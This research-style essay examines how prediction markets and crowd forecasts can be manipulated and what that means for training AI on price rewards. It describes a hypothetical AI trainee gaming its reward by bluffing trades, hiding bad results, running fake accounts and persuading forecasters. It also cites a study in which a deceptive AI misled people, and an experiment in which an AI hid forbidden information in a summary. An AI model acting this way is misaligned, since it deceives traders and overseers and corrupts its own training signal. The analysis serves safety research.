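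Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the sensor recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon and its reading began to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. According to NPR, an analysis found no such rise at any other weather station in the area.

The trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. A profit of that size implies an average price of about half a cent, so the people on the other side had treated 18°C as almost certain. They seem to have been right about the weather and lost because of the sensor, so better information about the weather would not have helped them.

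The sensor had recorded a similar jump on 6 April, when one user made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the equipment and filed a police complaint about tampering. When these reports appeared on 23 April, the police were still investigating, and a popular theory about a hair dryer was only a rumour. Polymarket had already switched to a sensor at another Paris airport. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the readings from Charles de Gaulle, so tampering for a bet could endanger people who have nothing to do with the market.

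In the second case, gamblers pressured a journalist, who describes it in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026). Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March, injuring nobody. A Polymarket contract paid if Iran struck Israel that day, but intercepted missiles didn't count, so people who had bet against a strike needed him to write that only fragments had landed.

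The bettors began by sending the correspondent polite emails. Someone then circulated a fabricated reply in which he appeared to agree to a correction, and a bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him to change the report. A man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened the correspondent's life and claimed to know where he lived and who his relatives were. The correspondent refused to change the report and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

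Much of the betting took place after the explosion. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) estimates that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. Holders of a particular cryptocurrency token vote to settle disputes on Polymarket. The Washington Post points out that late bettors were in effect betting on how these mostly anonymous voters would decide. They were forecasting a ruling they might be able to influence, rather than an attack.

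The correspondent told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered, but expected the demands to continue if he did. Contract payouts often depend on details like this. Few other people cared what exactly had landed in an empty forest, so probably no one would have challenged a quiet correction. The date a clerk entered a plant in a register might attract as little attention.

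Both incidents became public because someone noticed or complained. They cannot indicate how often bettors succeed without anyone finding out.

### Traders who can change the event

A trader may also be able to change the event itself, which is called outcome manipulation. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) analysed a company that runs a market on whether a project will finish on time. The traders are employees, who can help or hinder the project at some cost to themselves. They help if they have bet on success and hinder if they have bet against it.

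In the model, each employee increases this effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

$$c'(m) = \frac{b - p}{A}$$

Here $m$ is the employee's effort, which is negative for sabotage, and $c'(m)$ is the cost of a little more effort. The employee's estimate of the project's chance of success is $b$, the market price is $p$, and $A$ measures the employee's dislike of risk. Employees who disagree more with the price therefore do more to change the outcome.

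The optimist's efforts to help the project and the pessimist's efforts to harm it only partly cancel out, and the part that cancels is wasted. Suppose the price is 20 cents and two equally cautious employees put the chance of success at 50% and 6%. Their beliefs are 30 and 14 points away from the price, so the optimist makes the greater effort and the project benefits overall. If the price is above 50 cents, the pessimist makes the greater effort, so with two such traders, a market on a project that is going well makes the project a little more likely to fail.

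The price remains an accurate forecast in this model because everyone knows that the others are interfering and accounts for it. But the market has changed the project that the manager opened it to learn about.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, drop that assumption. In their model, Alice and Bob each have a private clue and decide the outcome by voting yes or no. The contract pays $1 if both vote yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote no. Before the vote, Alice trades with an automated market maker whose price starts at 50 cents. Bob may or may not trade after her. If he doesn't, he votes according to his clue.

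Suppose the market maker pays traders according to how much they reduce the squared error of the price, and Alice has raised the price to $p$. Bob can raise it to a dollar and vote yes, which earns him $(1-p)^2$. Or he can return it to 50 cents and vote no, which earns him $(p-0.5)^2$. The first choice earns him more when $p$ is below 0.75. Alice therefore stops at 75 cents, which leaves Bob enough profit to raise the price to a dollar and vote yes. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625.

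Alice and Bob have colluded without talking to each other, and Bob has ignored his clue. Even a small chance that he will trade can lead to this result. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's clue favours yes, her best strategy is to stop at 75 cents whenever the chance that he will trade is above about 5%. Others can then learn little from her price about what she knows. The final price matches the outcome perfectly, but only because the traders arranged the outcome to fit their bets.

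Chakraborty and Das present this as a worst case, because two people rarely control an event completely. A voter has almost no influence over the result of a national election, but the planner and the contractor in the desalination example have a great deal of influence over theirs. Their market would therefore be much closer to the worst case.

### Accuracy rewards and influence

A developer could base the reward on the eventual outcome instead of the market price, but the trainee could then gain by changing the outcome or the settlement. A planner that receives 1 if the register lists the plant as open, and 0 otherwise, benefits from a false entry just as the contractor does.

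A forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a similar incentive, even though it appears to have no stake in what happens. If an event has a 50% chance, an honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster can first push the chance to 90%, it can forecast 90% and expect

$$0.9 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.09$$

This is a large improvement. Pushing the chance down to 10% and forecasting 10% would work equally well. The forecaster gains by making the event more predictable, whether that means making it more likely or less likely.

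An honest forecast of an event with probability $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$. Raising the event's probability from 50% to 51% improves this score by 0.0001, while raising it from 80% to 81% improves it by 0.0061. A forecaster with a little influence over events therefore gains most by making likely events more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

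### Forecasts that change their own event

Publishing a forecast can by itself influence the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a bank run that makes it fail, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to stay at home, leaving the roads clear.

Suppose the lenders who finance the desalination plant follow a published forecast of the chance that it opens on time. If the forecast is 90%, they lend and the chance is 90%. If it is 5%, they withdraw and the chance falls to 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.0475, and lower scores are better. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore scores better by predicting failure, which stops the project, even if it never bets or lies.

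In other cases, the forecast with the best score is inaccurate. Suppose a published forecast $q$ changes the chance of success to

$$f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

The only accurate forecast is 50%, because $f(0.5) = 0.5$, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 0% leaves a 20% chance of success, so its expected score is 0.20, the same as for a forecast of 100%. The forecaster therefore scores better by exaggerating in either direction. This problem does not arise when nobody who could affect the event learns of the forecast beforehand.

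A market price can also change the event it forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to a model by the economists Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel in which a trader borrows a company's shares and sells them, which lowers the share price. The lower price leads the company to invest less, which makes it less valuable. The trader then buys the shares back more cheaply.

If lenders to the desalination project watch the contract's price, the trainee could benefit in a similar way. Suppose the price starts at 60 cents, the chance of an on-time opening starts at 60%, and every 10-cent rise in the price attracts enough lending to add 5 percentage points to that chance. If the trainee pushes the price to 70 cents, the contract's expected value rises to 65 cents. A buyer at 70 cents then expects to lose 5 cents per contract, instead of the 10 they would expect to lose if the price didn't affect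 lending. A trader who sells at 70 cents to correct the price also expects to make only half as much.

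## Spreading information to move traders and crowd forecasts

A trainee can also raise the price by changing what traders believe, without altering the event or the register. This violates the fifth premise of the subsidy argument, that the manipulator does not supply the evidence others rely on. The trainee could bluff by making a trade that others will misread as news. It could make a false or selective statement, such as a progress report that leaves out the failed pump test. It could also time the release of true information, for example by announcing a new permit ten minutes before the developer reads the price and a pump failure ten minutes after.

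### Trading against one's own information

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes. In the markets they studied, which use Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, a trader who can trade only once does best by moving the price to an honest estimate, but one who can trade twice may do better by misleading the others first.

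In their example, Alice and Bob each toss a coin and see only their own result. A contract pays $1 if both coins landed heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the coins are fair, the price starts at 25 cents and the constant $b$ in the pricing formula is 100.

If Alice has tails, she knows the contract is worthless, and she can make $28.77 by selling until the price is zero. Or she can pretend to have heads by buying until the price is 50 cents, which costs her $40.55. If Bob also has tails, he sells and she loses the $40.55. If he has heads, he takes her purchase as a sign that she does too, and he raises the price further. If he raises it to 90 cents, she makes $230.26 by then selling. Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff earns her $74.58 on average.

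Bob can work this out too, so he shouldn't fully trust her purchase. Chen and colleagues limited Alice to these two choices and calculated how often she bluffs in equilibrium. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and Bob raises the price only to 75 cents when he has heads. She then earns $28.77 on average by bluffing, the same as she would by trading honestly.

Alice corrects the price with her last trade, but a developer who reads the price after her first purchase will see 50 cents for a contract that pays out only three times in eight. If that reading determined Alice's reward, she would have no reason to correct the price afterwards.

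### When honest trading pays better

Whether bluffing pays depends on how the traders' clues are related. Under the scoring rule, the traders' combined profit depends only on the first and last prices. The last price reflects both clues no matter how Alice trades first, so she earns whatever part of that profit Bob doesn't. In the coin example, her clue makes his more valuable, because once he knows that she has heads, his coin decides the bet. She therefore wants to reveal as little as possible before he trades.

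The incentive is different when both clues are about the same fact. Suppose two engineers inspect the desalination plant's pumps, which are equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each reaches the right conclusion two times in three. A contract pays if the pumps are sound. Once one engineer has traded, the other has less new information to add, so each earns more by trading first.

| Expected profit | Two coins | Two inspections of the same pumps |
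|---|---|---|
| Trading honestly before the other trader | $21.58 | $5.66 |
| Waiting until the other trader has traded | $34.66 | $5.04 |

Chen and colleagues proved that honest trading is the only equilibrium when the clues are connected only through the truth about the event, as with the inspections. If the clues are unrelated, like the coins or the votes in an election, honest trading is not an equilibrium. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes clues of the first kind as substitutes and links bluffing to clues that are complements. Chen and colleagues also propose a market that discounts later trades, which makes it less profitable to bluff first and correct the price later.

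A construction deadline usually depends on several separate things going right. If the trainee knows about the pumps and an official knows about the permit, their knowledge resembles the two coins, and a trainee rewarded for trading profit could gain by bluffing. A planner rewarded with the price has a reason to buy no matter how the clues are related, because it doesn't need to win back the money it spends.

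### Rumours and announcements

Making a statement takes less money than trading. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has good information but too little money to exploit it fully. The investor trades and then gives followers an imprecise tip, and their trades move the price. Because the tip is imprecise, the followers sometimes move the price too far, which lets the investor profit again by trading in the opposite direction. The followers also profit on average, at the expense of people who trade for other reasons, so they have reason to keep listening.

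Real investors also have some reason to take rumours seriously, since a surprisingly large fraction of takeover rumours come true, according to HEC Paris' *Why investors trade unverified rumors*. People may act even on rumours they distrust. In two simulated stock markets, DiFonzo and Bordia found that rumours led participants to trade less profitably, even though the participants called the sources unreliable.

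*Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (Barbosa, 2011) models a manipulator who buys or sells an asset, makes an announcement, waits for the price to react and then closes the position. Investors can judge the announcement by the speaker's track record or by comparing it with other sources. If they had no other source and believed every announcement, the manipulator would say whatever moved the price most, true or not. An independent source gives the manipulator a reason to be honest, because a true announcement is more likely to match what investors find out for themselves.

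In Barbosa's model, investors understand the manipulator's incentives and discount the announcement by the right amount, so even an announcement that might be false makes prices more accurate than no announcement. The manipulator prefers well-informed investors and penalties for lying, because both make honest announcements easier to believe.

But the free announcement leads some investors to stop paying for their own research, which gives the manipulator more reason to lie. In Hanson and Oprea's model, by contrast, a manipulator's trades draw more people into research. Barbosa still finds that accuracy improves overall, but this result depends on investors knowing what the manipulator wants and having another source of information. Traders in the desalination contract may have neither.

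### What silence reveals

The trainee can also mislead traders without saying anything false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has a pump test result when the developer reads the price. A good result would justify a price of 80 cents and a bad one 40 cents. Good and bad results are equally likely, so the price starts at 60 cents. The trainee publishes good results and hides bad ones.

If traders suspect nothing when the trainee hides a bad result, the price stays at 60 cents, which is 20 cents too high. If they know the trainee hides bad results, they treat its silence as mildly bad news. When it is silent, it has no result two-thirds of the time and is hiding a bad one the other third, so the price falls to about 53 cents. The trainee still gains 13 cents by hiding a bad result.

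Delaying a bad result until just after the reading has the same effect on the reward as hiding it. Such delays are hard to police because every statement is true and traders eventually get the information. Timing a release can also be innocent. Barbosa describes investors who have already traded on true information and can collect their profit sooner by publishing it. That kind of release makes the price more accurate, whereas a selective release before the reading can make it less accurate.

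### Reputation and false names

People who want to be believed in the future have a reason not to mislead others now, but pseudonyms weaken this restraint. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then rebounded sharply, and he identified more than $20.1 billion of mispricing. He attributes this mainly to attackers who traded options on the shares, and argues that manipulators could abandon a discredited name and start again under another.

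The short seller Carson Block disputes this. According to The Japan Times (2022), Block argued that most of the authors had disclosed no bet against the company, and that earnings announcements might explain the suspicious trading. He also accused Mitts of a conflict of interest, because Mitts had consulted for companies that short sellers had targeted. Block has an interest too. Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha* reports separate research by Travis Dyer and Eunjee Kim, which suggests that investors were already wary of anonymous articles, though they could be wary on average and still fall for some attacks.

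An AI that can open accounts freely has less to lose if one account's reputation is damaged. It could also pose as several sources, which would make it harder for traders to check one report against others. Suppose traders think the plant has a 60% chance of opening on time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a typical report on it is right two times in three. One favourable report doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Five favourable reports from independent sources would raise them to 48 to 1, or 98%. If one AI wrote all five, they provide no more evidence than the first report alone.

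Traders can ignore new accounts, so the AI would need to prepare accounts in advance. Because the developer publishes the plans, traders can also keep a record of them, and after a few hundred they might know how far to discount the trainee's optimism. But each training update changes the trainee, so the record describes earlier versions. And if the developer rewards each plan separately, a misleading plan can earn a high reward while the loss of trust lowers the rewards of later plans.

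### False and selective polls in 2026

In August 2026, a little-known company called Median Strategies posted fake election polls. PBS Wisconsin reports that the company's posts about Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on Kalshi or Polymarket. The market on the Los Angeles mayoral election reacted after candidate Karen Bass shared the false numbers. On Kalshi, the price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the company's post. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favour. A typical trade in that race had been under $10.

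A two-cent move in a thin market is weak evidence, though the burst of trading makes a coincidence less likely. The motive is also uncertain. NPR's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that people quickly assumed someone had invented the poll to profit from the price change.

Kalshi's usual answer to such worries, repeated in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026), is that other buyers cancel out attempts to manipulate the odds. This is the subsidy argument, but traders who believe a false poll will not bet against it, and those who doubt it need some evidence that it is false.

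Campaigns can get a similar effect from real polls. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* notes that campaigns and their allies pay for many election polls, which lets them publish the results they like. Sean Clegg, an adviser to California's governor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that poll numbers move prediction markets, which he sees as a growing influence on donors and primary voters.

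AI-generated falsehoods already reach traders, even when no one is trying to manipulate the market. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) found that the AI-written news timelines on Polymarket's site cite stories that don't exist. Traders who rely on the same timeline could all make the same mistake.

### Why nobody corrects a crowd forecast

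A crowd forecast lacks even the market's correction, because nobody can profit by trading against a bad estimate. If someone inflates a crowd forecast from 60% to 80%, a forecaster who notices can enter 60% only once, which barely moves the crowd forecast, and moving it further wouldn't improve their score. Because platforms compare forecasters with one another, someone who knows the crowd is wrong also has some reason to keep quiet.

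*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a large tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of forecasters' estimates. It adds that social influence can destroy the independence that a crowd's accuracy depends on. If a platform shows the crowd forecast while people are still answering, a false estimate can sway honest forecasters, much as a false price can mislead traders.

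A median protects a crowd forecast from extreme estimates, but not from large numbers of them. Suppose 100 honest forecasters have estimates spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and an attacker adds accounts that all say 99%. If the attacker controls a fraction $\rho$ of all the accounts, and $\rho$ is below one half, the median moves to the honest estimate that ranks a fraction

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

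of the way up from the lowest. With one-third of the accounts, the attacker moves the median three-quarters of the way up the honest range, to 70%.

| Accounts added at 99% | Average | Median | Median if new accounts get a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 63.5% | 62% | 60.2% |
| 50 | 73% | 70% | 61% |
| 90 | 78.5% | 78% | 61.8% |
| 150 | 83.4% | 99% | 63% |

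Once the attacker has a majority, the median is worse than the average, because the honest estimates no longer affect it. Many questions have far fewer than 100 forecasters, so the attacker may not need many accounts. Metaculus also gives recent estimates extra weight, which would help an attacker whose accounts all answer just before the reading.

The last column shows why weighting forecasters by their track records helps. But an attacker can build good records for its accounts by forecasting honestly or by copying market prices, which would have beaten most of the AI entries that Dominus examined. The attacker could then submit false forecasts on the one question that matters. If the true chance is 60%, answering 99% worsens an account's expected Brier score on that question by $(0.99-0.60)^2 \approx 0.15$, or by less than 0.001 when averaged over 200 questions.

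A platform can limit the number of accounts directly by verifying identities, charging for accounts or fixing the panel of forecasters before it publishes the question. A closed panel like Metaculus's ten Pros excludes fake accounts, but the trainee could still try to persuade its members. Suppose their ten estimates are evenly spaced from 42% to 78%. If the trainee persuades any two of the five lowest forecasters to say 90%, the median rises from 60% to 68%.

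### Evidence on AI persuasion

There is no direct evidence that AI persuasion or automated accounts have distorted a live market or crowd forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) says that research on how AI amplifies prediction-market signals is limited and that its own strongest claims are speculative. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, leaves the effects of such bots on live markets to future work. Existing experiments measure how AI advice affects individuals.

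Forecasters act on AI advice. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. They designed one assistant to give careful advice and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. The second assistant gave poor advice but wasn't trying to move people towards a particular forecast, so its effect on accuracy is only weak evidence about deliberate deception.

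Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested deception in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions drawn from trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some worked alone and got 70.2% right. The others chatted with either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them.

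| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Guessing would have produced 50%, so the deceptive AI removed about three-quarters of people's advantage over guessing. A follow-up used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. It found a similar drop, from 75.3% to 57.8%.

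These figures combine all the types of question, and choosing between two answers differs from estimating a probability. The participants also could not search the web, which forecasters and traders normally do. On the other hand, both models are far less capable than those of late 2026, and the participants knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

Participants also learned to distrust the AI. Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, because people became less willing to follow it when it argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer despite its arguments, they followed 60.5% of its later recommendations, down from 72.6%. Reputation therefore had some effect within a single conversation, but an AI that approached each forecaster under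 a new name might keep most of its initial advantage.

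## Proposals to train AI on prices and crowd forecasts

An AI's ability to mislead traders or forecasters affects its own training only if a developer uses market prices or crowd forecasts as rewards. Several groups have trained language models on prediction-market questions, and other researchers have proposed using a market to evaluate an AI's actions. The models trained so far in this research learned from prices or outcomes that had already been recorded, but such a market would have to be live.

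### Noisy outcomes and biased prices

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for price rewards. The ideal target for a forecaster would be the event's probability given what anyone could have known on the day of the forecast, but nobody can observe that probability. A developer can observe the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. If a desalination plant had a 60% chance of opening on time and then opened late, a forecast of 0% would earn the highest outcome reward.

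This noise is large compared with the average difference in reward that the trainee has to learn from. Suppose 60% is the right forecast and the trainee is choosing between 50% and 60%. Under the Brier score, the better forecast gains 0.09 if the plant opens on time and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.01. Four times in ten, the worse forecast gets the higher reward, by eleven times the average advantage. If the target is a market price of 60 cents, the better forecast scores better by 0.01 every time.

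But prices can be wrong in the same direction again and again. Lee and colleagues separate errors that average out, such as the luck of which forecasters took part, from a bias that the whole crowd shares. More data removes only the first kind. Suppose a developer has $N$ similar questions, each with a true probability $p$, and wants to estimate $p$. The average outcome has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. The average price has an expected squared error of $b^2 + s^2/N$, where $b$ is the shared bias and $s$ is the typical size of the random error. Outcomes therefore give the better estimate when

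$$N > \frac{p(1-p) - s^2}{b^2}$$

If $p$ is 60%, the random error is 10 points and the bias is 5 points, this takes more than 92 similar questions. Lee and colleagues make the same comparison with a simulation. They recommend training on prices for events with few precedents, such as presidential elections, and on outcomes for events with many.

In the model, the bias comes from the crowd. An AI in training that could keep every price 20 points too high would add a much larger bias, and by the same formula, outcomes would become the better training target from the sixth question onwards.

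### A later price in place of the outcome

Many questions are still unresolved when a developer wants to train on them. Lee and colleagues suggest that a later price can stand in for the missing outcome, especially if that price has moved close to 0% or 100%. They also found conditions under which a later price is a better training target than either the original price or the outcome.

Suppose the plant's pumps are tested in February and have an even chance of passing. The plant has an 80% chance of opening on time if they pass and 20% if they fail, so the right forecast in December is 50%. If traders wrongly give the pumps a 70% chance of passing, the December price is 62 cents. By March everyone knows the result, and the price is either 80 or 20 cents. Over many such projects the March price averages 50 cents, so it doesn't have the December price's bias. The March price also varies less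 than the outcomes do, with a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25.

For questions without a market, Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's later forecast, made with newer information, as the training target. This would extend training to questions that no contract could settle, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. They warn that an inaccurate model would supply a noisy target. If the later forecast comes from the model being trained, that model also sets its own target without the outside check that other traders provide.

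### Combining the price and the outcome

A forecaster that learns only to match prices will struggle to beat them, so Lee and colleagues want developers to use prices alongside outcomes. They describe a method from a 2024 paper by Danny Halawi and co-authors, which accepted any forecast within 15 percentage points of the price on the side of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, it accepted forecasts from 60% to 75%. This kept one surprising result from pushing the forecast all the way to 0% or 100%. Halawi and co-authors trained on about 3,700 questions, after discarding subjective ones, such as whether a user would finish their homework, and markets with few participants.

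One of Lee and colleagues' own suggestions is to keep an outcome reward and add a penalty for straying from the price. They would measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The arithmetic is easier with squared errors. If a fraction $w$ of the reward depends on the price $m$ and the rest on the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected reward is

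$$q = (1-w)\,p + w\,m$$

When the true chance is 50% and someone has pushed the price to 70 cents, a forecast of 60% scores best on average if the outcome and the price have equal weight. Lee and colleagues would give the price less weight in markets with few participants. With a weight of 10% on the price, the best forecast would be 52%.

They suggest the lower weight because small crowds are noisier, but it also limits the damage when someone pushes the price with little money. But it makes the reward depend more on the outcome in thin markets. For the desalination contract, most of the reward would again have to wait until June.

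### Training on Polymarket prices alone

Lee and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not train a model on these rewards. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on prices alone, using versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, had another AI summarise the news about each one, and recorded the market price at the time of the summary. The models made 16 forecasts for each question, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared the rewards of those forecasts with one another.

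The reward was the negative of the cross-entropy between forecast and price, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The smallest model's error fell from 1.66 to 0.42 with training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had not been trained to match these prices, had an error of 0.62 on the same questions. The error measures how far forecasts were from Polymarket's price, not from what happened, though Levy describes the result as better forecasting.

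Model size made little difference after training, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel-Iran ceasefire would have settled as "yes". The trainee answered 100%, while the market price was close to zero.

Levy also tested the noise argument on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for how close it came to the right answer. A second was rewarded for how close it came to a random target, which for an answer of 60 was 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers was right 67.5% of the time, so the noisy rewards seem to have done harm.

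This probably exaggerates the disadvantage of outcomes, because Levy's version of GRPO divided the rewards on each question by their spread. Other researchers later found that removing this step improves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. In a note added in October 2026, Levy accepts for this reason that the step weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

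A short calculation suggests why. With the Brier score, each outcome pulls the forecast $q$ towards it in proportion to the distance between them, so the upward and downward pulls cancel when $q$ equals the true probability. Dividing by the spread leaves only the direction of each pull. If 60% of the events happen, 60% of the pulls go up and 40% go down with equal strength, so the forecast keeps climbing towards 100%. A price target avoids this because the pull reverses once the forecast passes the price.

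The calculation can't explain another of Levy's failures, in which models trained on settled questions, with access to old versions of Wikipedia pages, ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes.

### Training on settled questions

Outcome rewards have worked better with more data. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on settled prediction-market questions accompanied by news headlines. They used about 10,000 questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. Lee and colleagues report that training on the Polymarket questions improved the model's Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197, matching OpenAI's much larger o1.

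Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets on Polymarket and estimated a return of more than 10%. The simulation used archived prices, which its bets could not move, so a real trader would probably have earned less, particularly in thinly traded markets.

The contrast with Levy's results fits the argument about noise and bias, since training on outcomes worked badly with a few hundred examples and well with thousands, although the models and algorithms also differed. But each question still has only one recorded outcome, and Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can drift towards forecasts of 0 or 100%, which earn high rewards in training but teach it little about weighing evidence.

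Two projects from 2026 extended this method. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Jeen and co-authors trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The trained model finished slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training added 7 points to its score when the prompts included background research and 3 points when they didn't.

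In that project and in Turtel and colleagues', the developers collected the background information before training, whereas Afifi and colleagues let their model search for it. They trained a version of Qwen 3.5 on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions in a single pass. For each question, the model could run up to three web searches, read pages and look up economic data, but filters removed anything published after the forecast date. The model could not see the market price. Its reward was one minus its Brier score, or 0.55 if it gave no forecast, less than the 0.75 it could get by always answering 50%.

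| Forecaster | Brier score on all 265 test questions | Brier score on the 104 questions priced between 30 and 70 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Polymarket price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model finished ahead of four leading models at about 5% of Claude Opus 4.5's cost. But none of these models did better than answering 50% to every question, and the market price did much better. Training did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 18.5 to 12.8 points. The share of questions it answered also rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

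Afifi and colleagues found that showing the models the market price improved their scores to between 0.186 and 0.215. Seeing the price helped far more than any training did. This explains why prices are appealing as a training target and why researchers hide them when measuring a model's own forecasting.

### When the outcome is itself a market price

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, rewarded models according to later returns on S&P 500 shares. The return that a model has to forecast is a change in a market price, so anyone who moves the price also changes the outcome.

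The model looks up past prices and news, then forecasts how much a share's price will change over a horizon of one to 126 trading days. It scores zero if it gets the direction wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how close the forecast is to the actual change. If the share rises 5%, a forecast of +3% scores about 75 out of 100, and a forecast of +0.5% scores about 18.

Guo and colleagues first trained their models to imitate successful investigations written by another model with access to the answers, and then used reinforcement learning.

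| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | 27.4 | 46.3 | 54.7 |

The best untrained frontier model scored 52.4, and a simple rule that extrapolates recent trends scored 42.0. All these scores are inflated because Guo and colleagues kept only test questions on which the evidence available at the time pointed to what later happened. On all 412 candidate questions from the most recent period, the larger model scored 35.2, the trend rule 28.3 and the smaller model 25.9.

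The scoring rule also encourages large forecasts. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, the honest average forecast is zero, which always scores zero, while a forecast of +5% scores 100 half the time. This probably explains some of the improvement, since most of the gain came from the size of the forecasts and not their direction. But larger forecasts alone cannot explain all of it, because when Guo and colleagues multiplied the untrained smaller model's forecasts by the best constant, its score rose only to 31.6.

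Guo and colleagues' model could not have influenced these returns, because it placed no orders and the last price used in training dated from December 2023. A model that traded shares while learning from their live prices could influence the returns it was trained on. The researchers measure returns from each day's volume-weighted average price. This would be harder to move than a closing price, for the same reason that Polymarket's 60-second average made late Bitcoin trades less effective.

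### A market that judges an agent's steps

Market prices could also be used to evaluate an AI's actions, as with the planner in the desalination example. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) mentions this possibility as part of a method for keeping agents from learning long schemes that raise their reward in ways humans cannot follow. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. Later rewards do not count towards earlier steps, so an agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick unless the overseer also approves of the set-up.

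This requires an overseer who can predict the value of a step. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to predict this, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They range from the overseer asking whether the step would help them finish the task themselves to letting the agent carry out the whole plan and rewarding the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The third option is to consult a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.

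Farquhar and colleagues also explain how a market could fail. In one of their experiments, an AI summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. It wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, which predicted repayment perfectly in the artificial data. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learned to hide the nationality in its summary.

Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward for the loan decision. The overseer would see the high price and approve the summary, without knowing that the approval rewarded a trick. The price would be accurate, and nobody would have manipulated the market, but the price would not show why traders expected a high reward.

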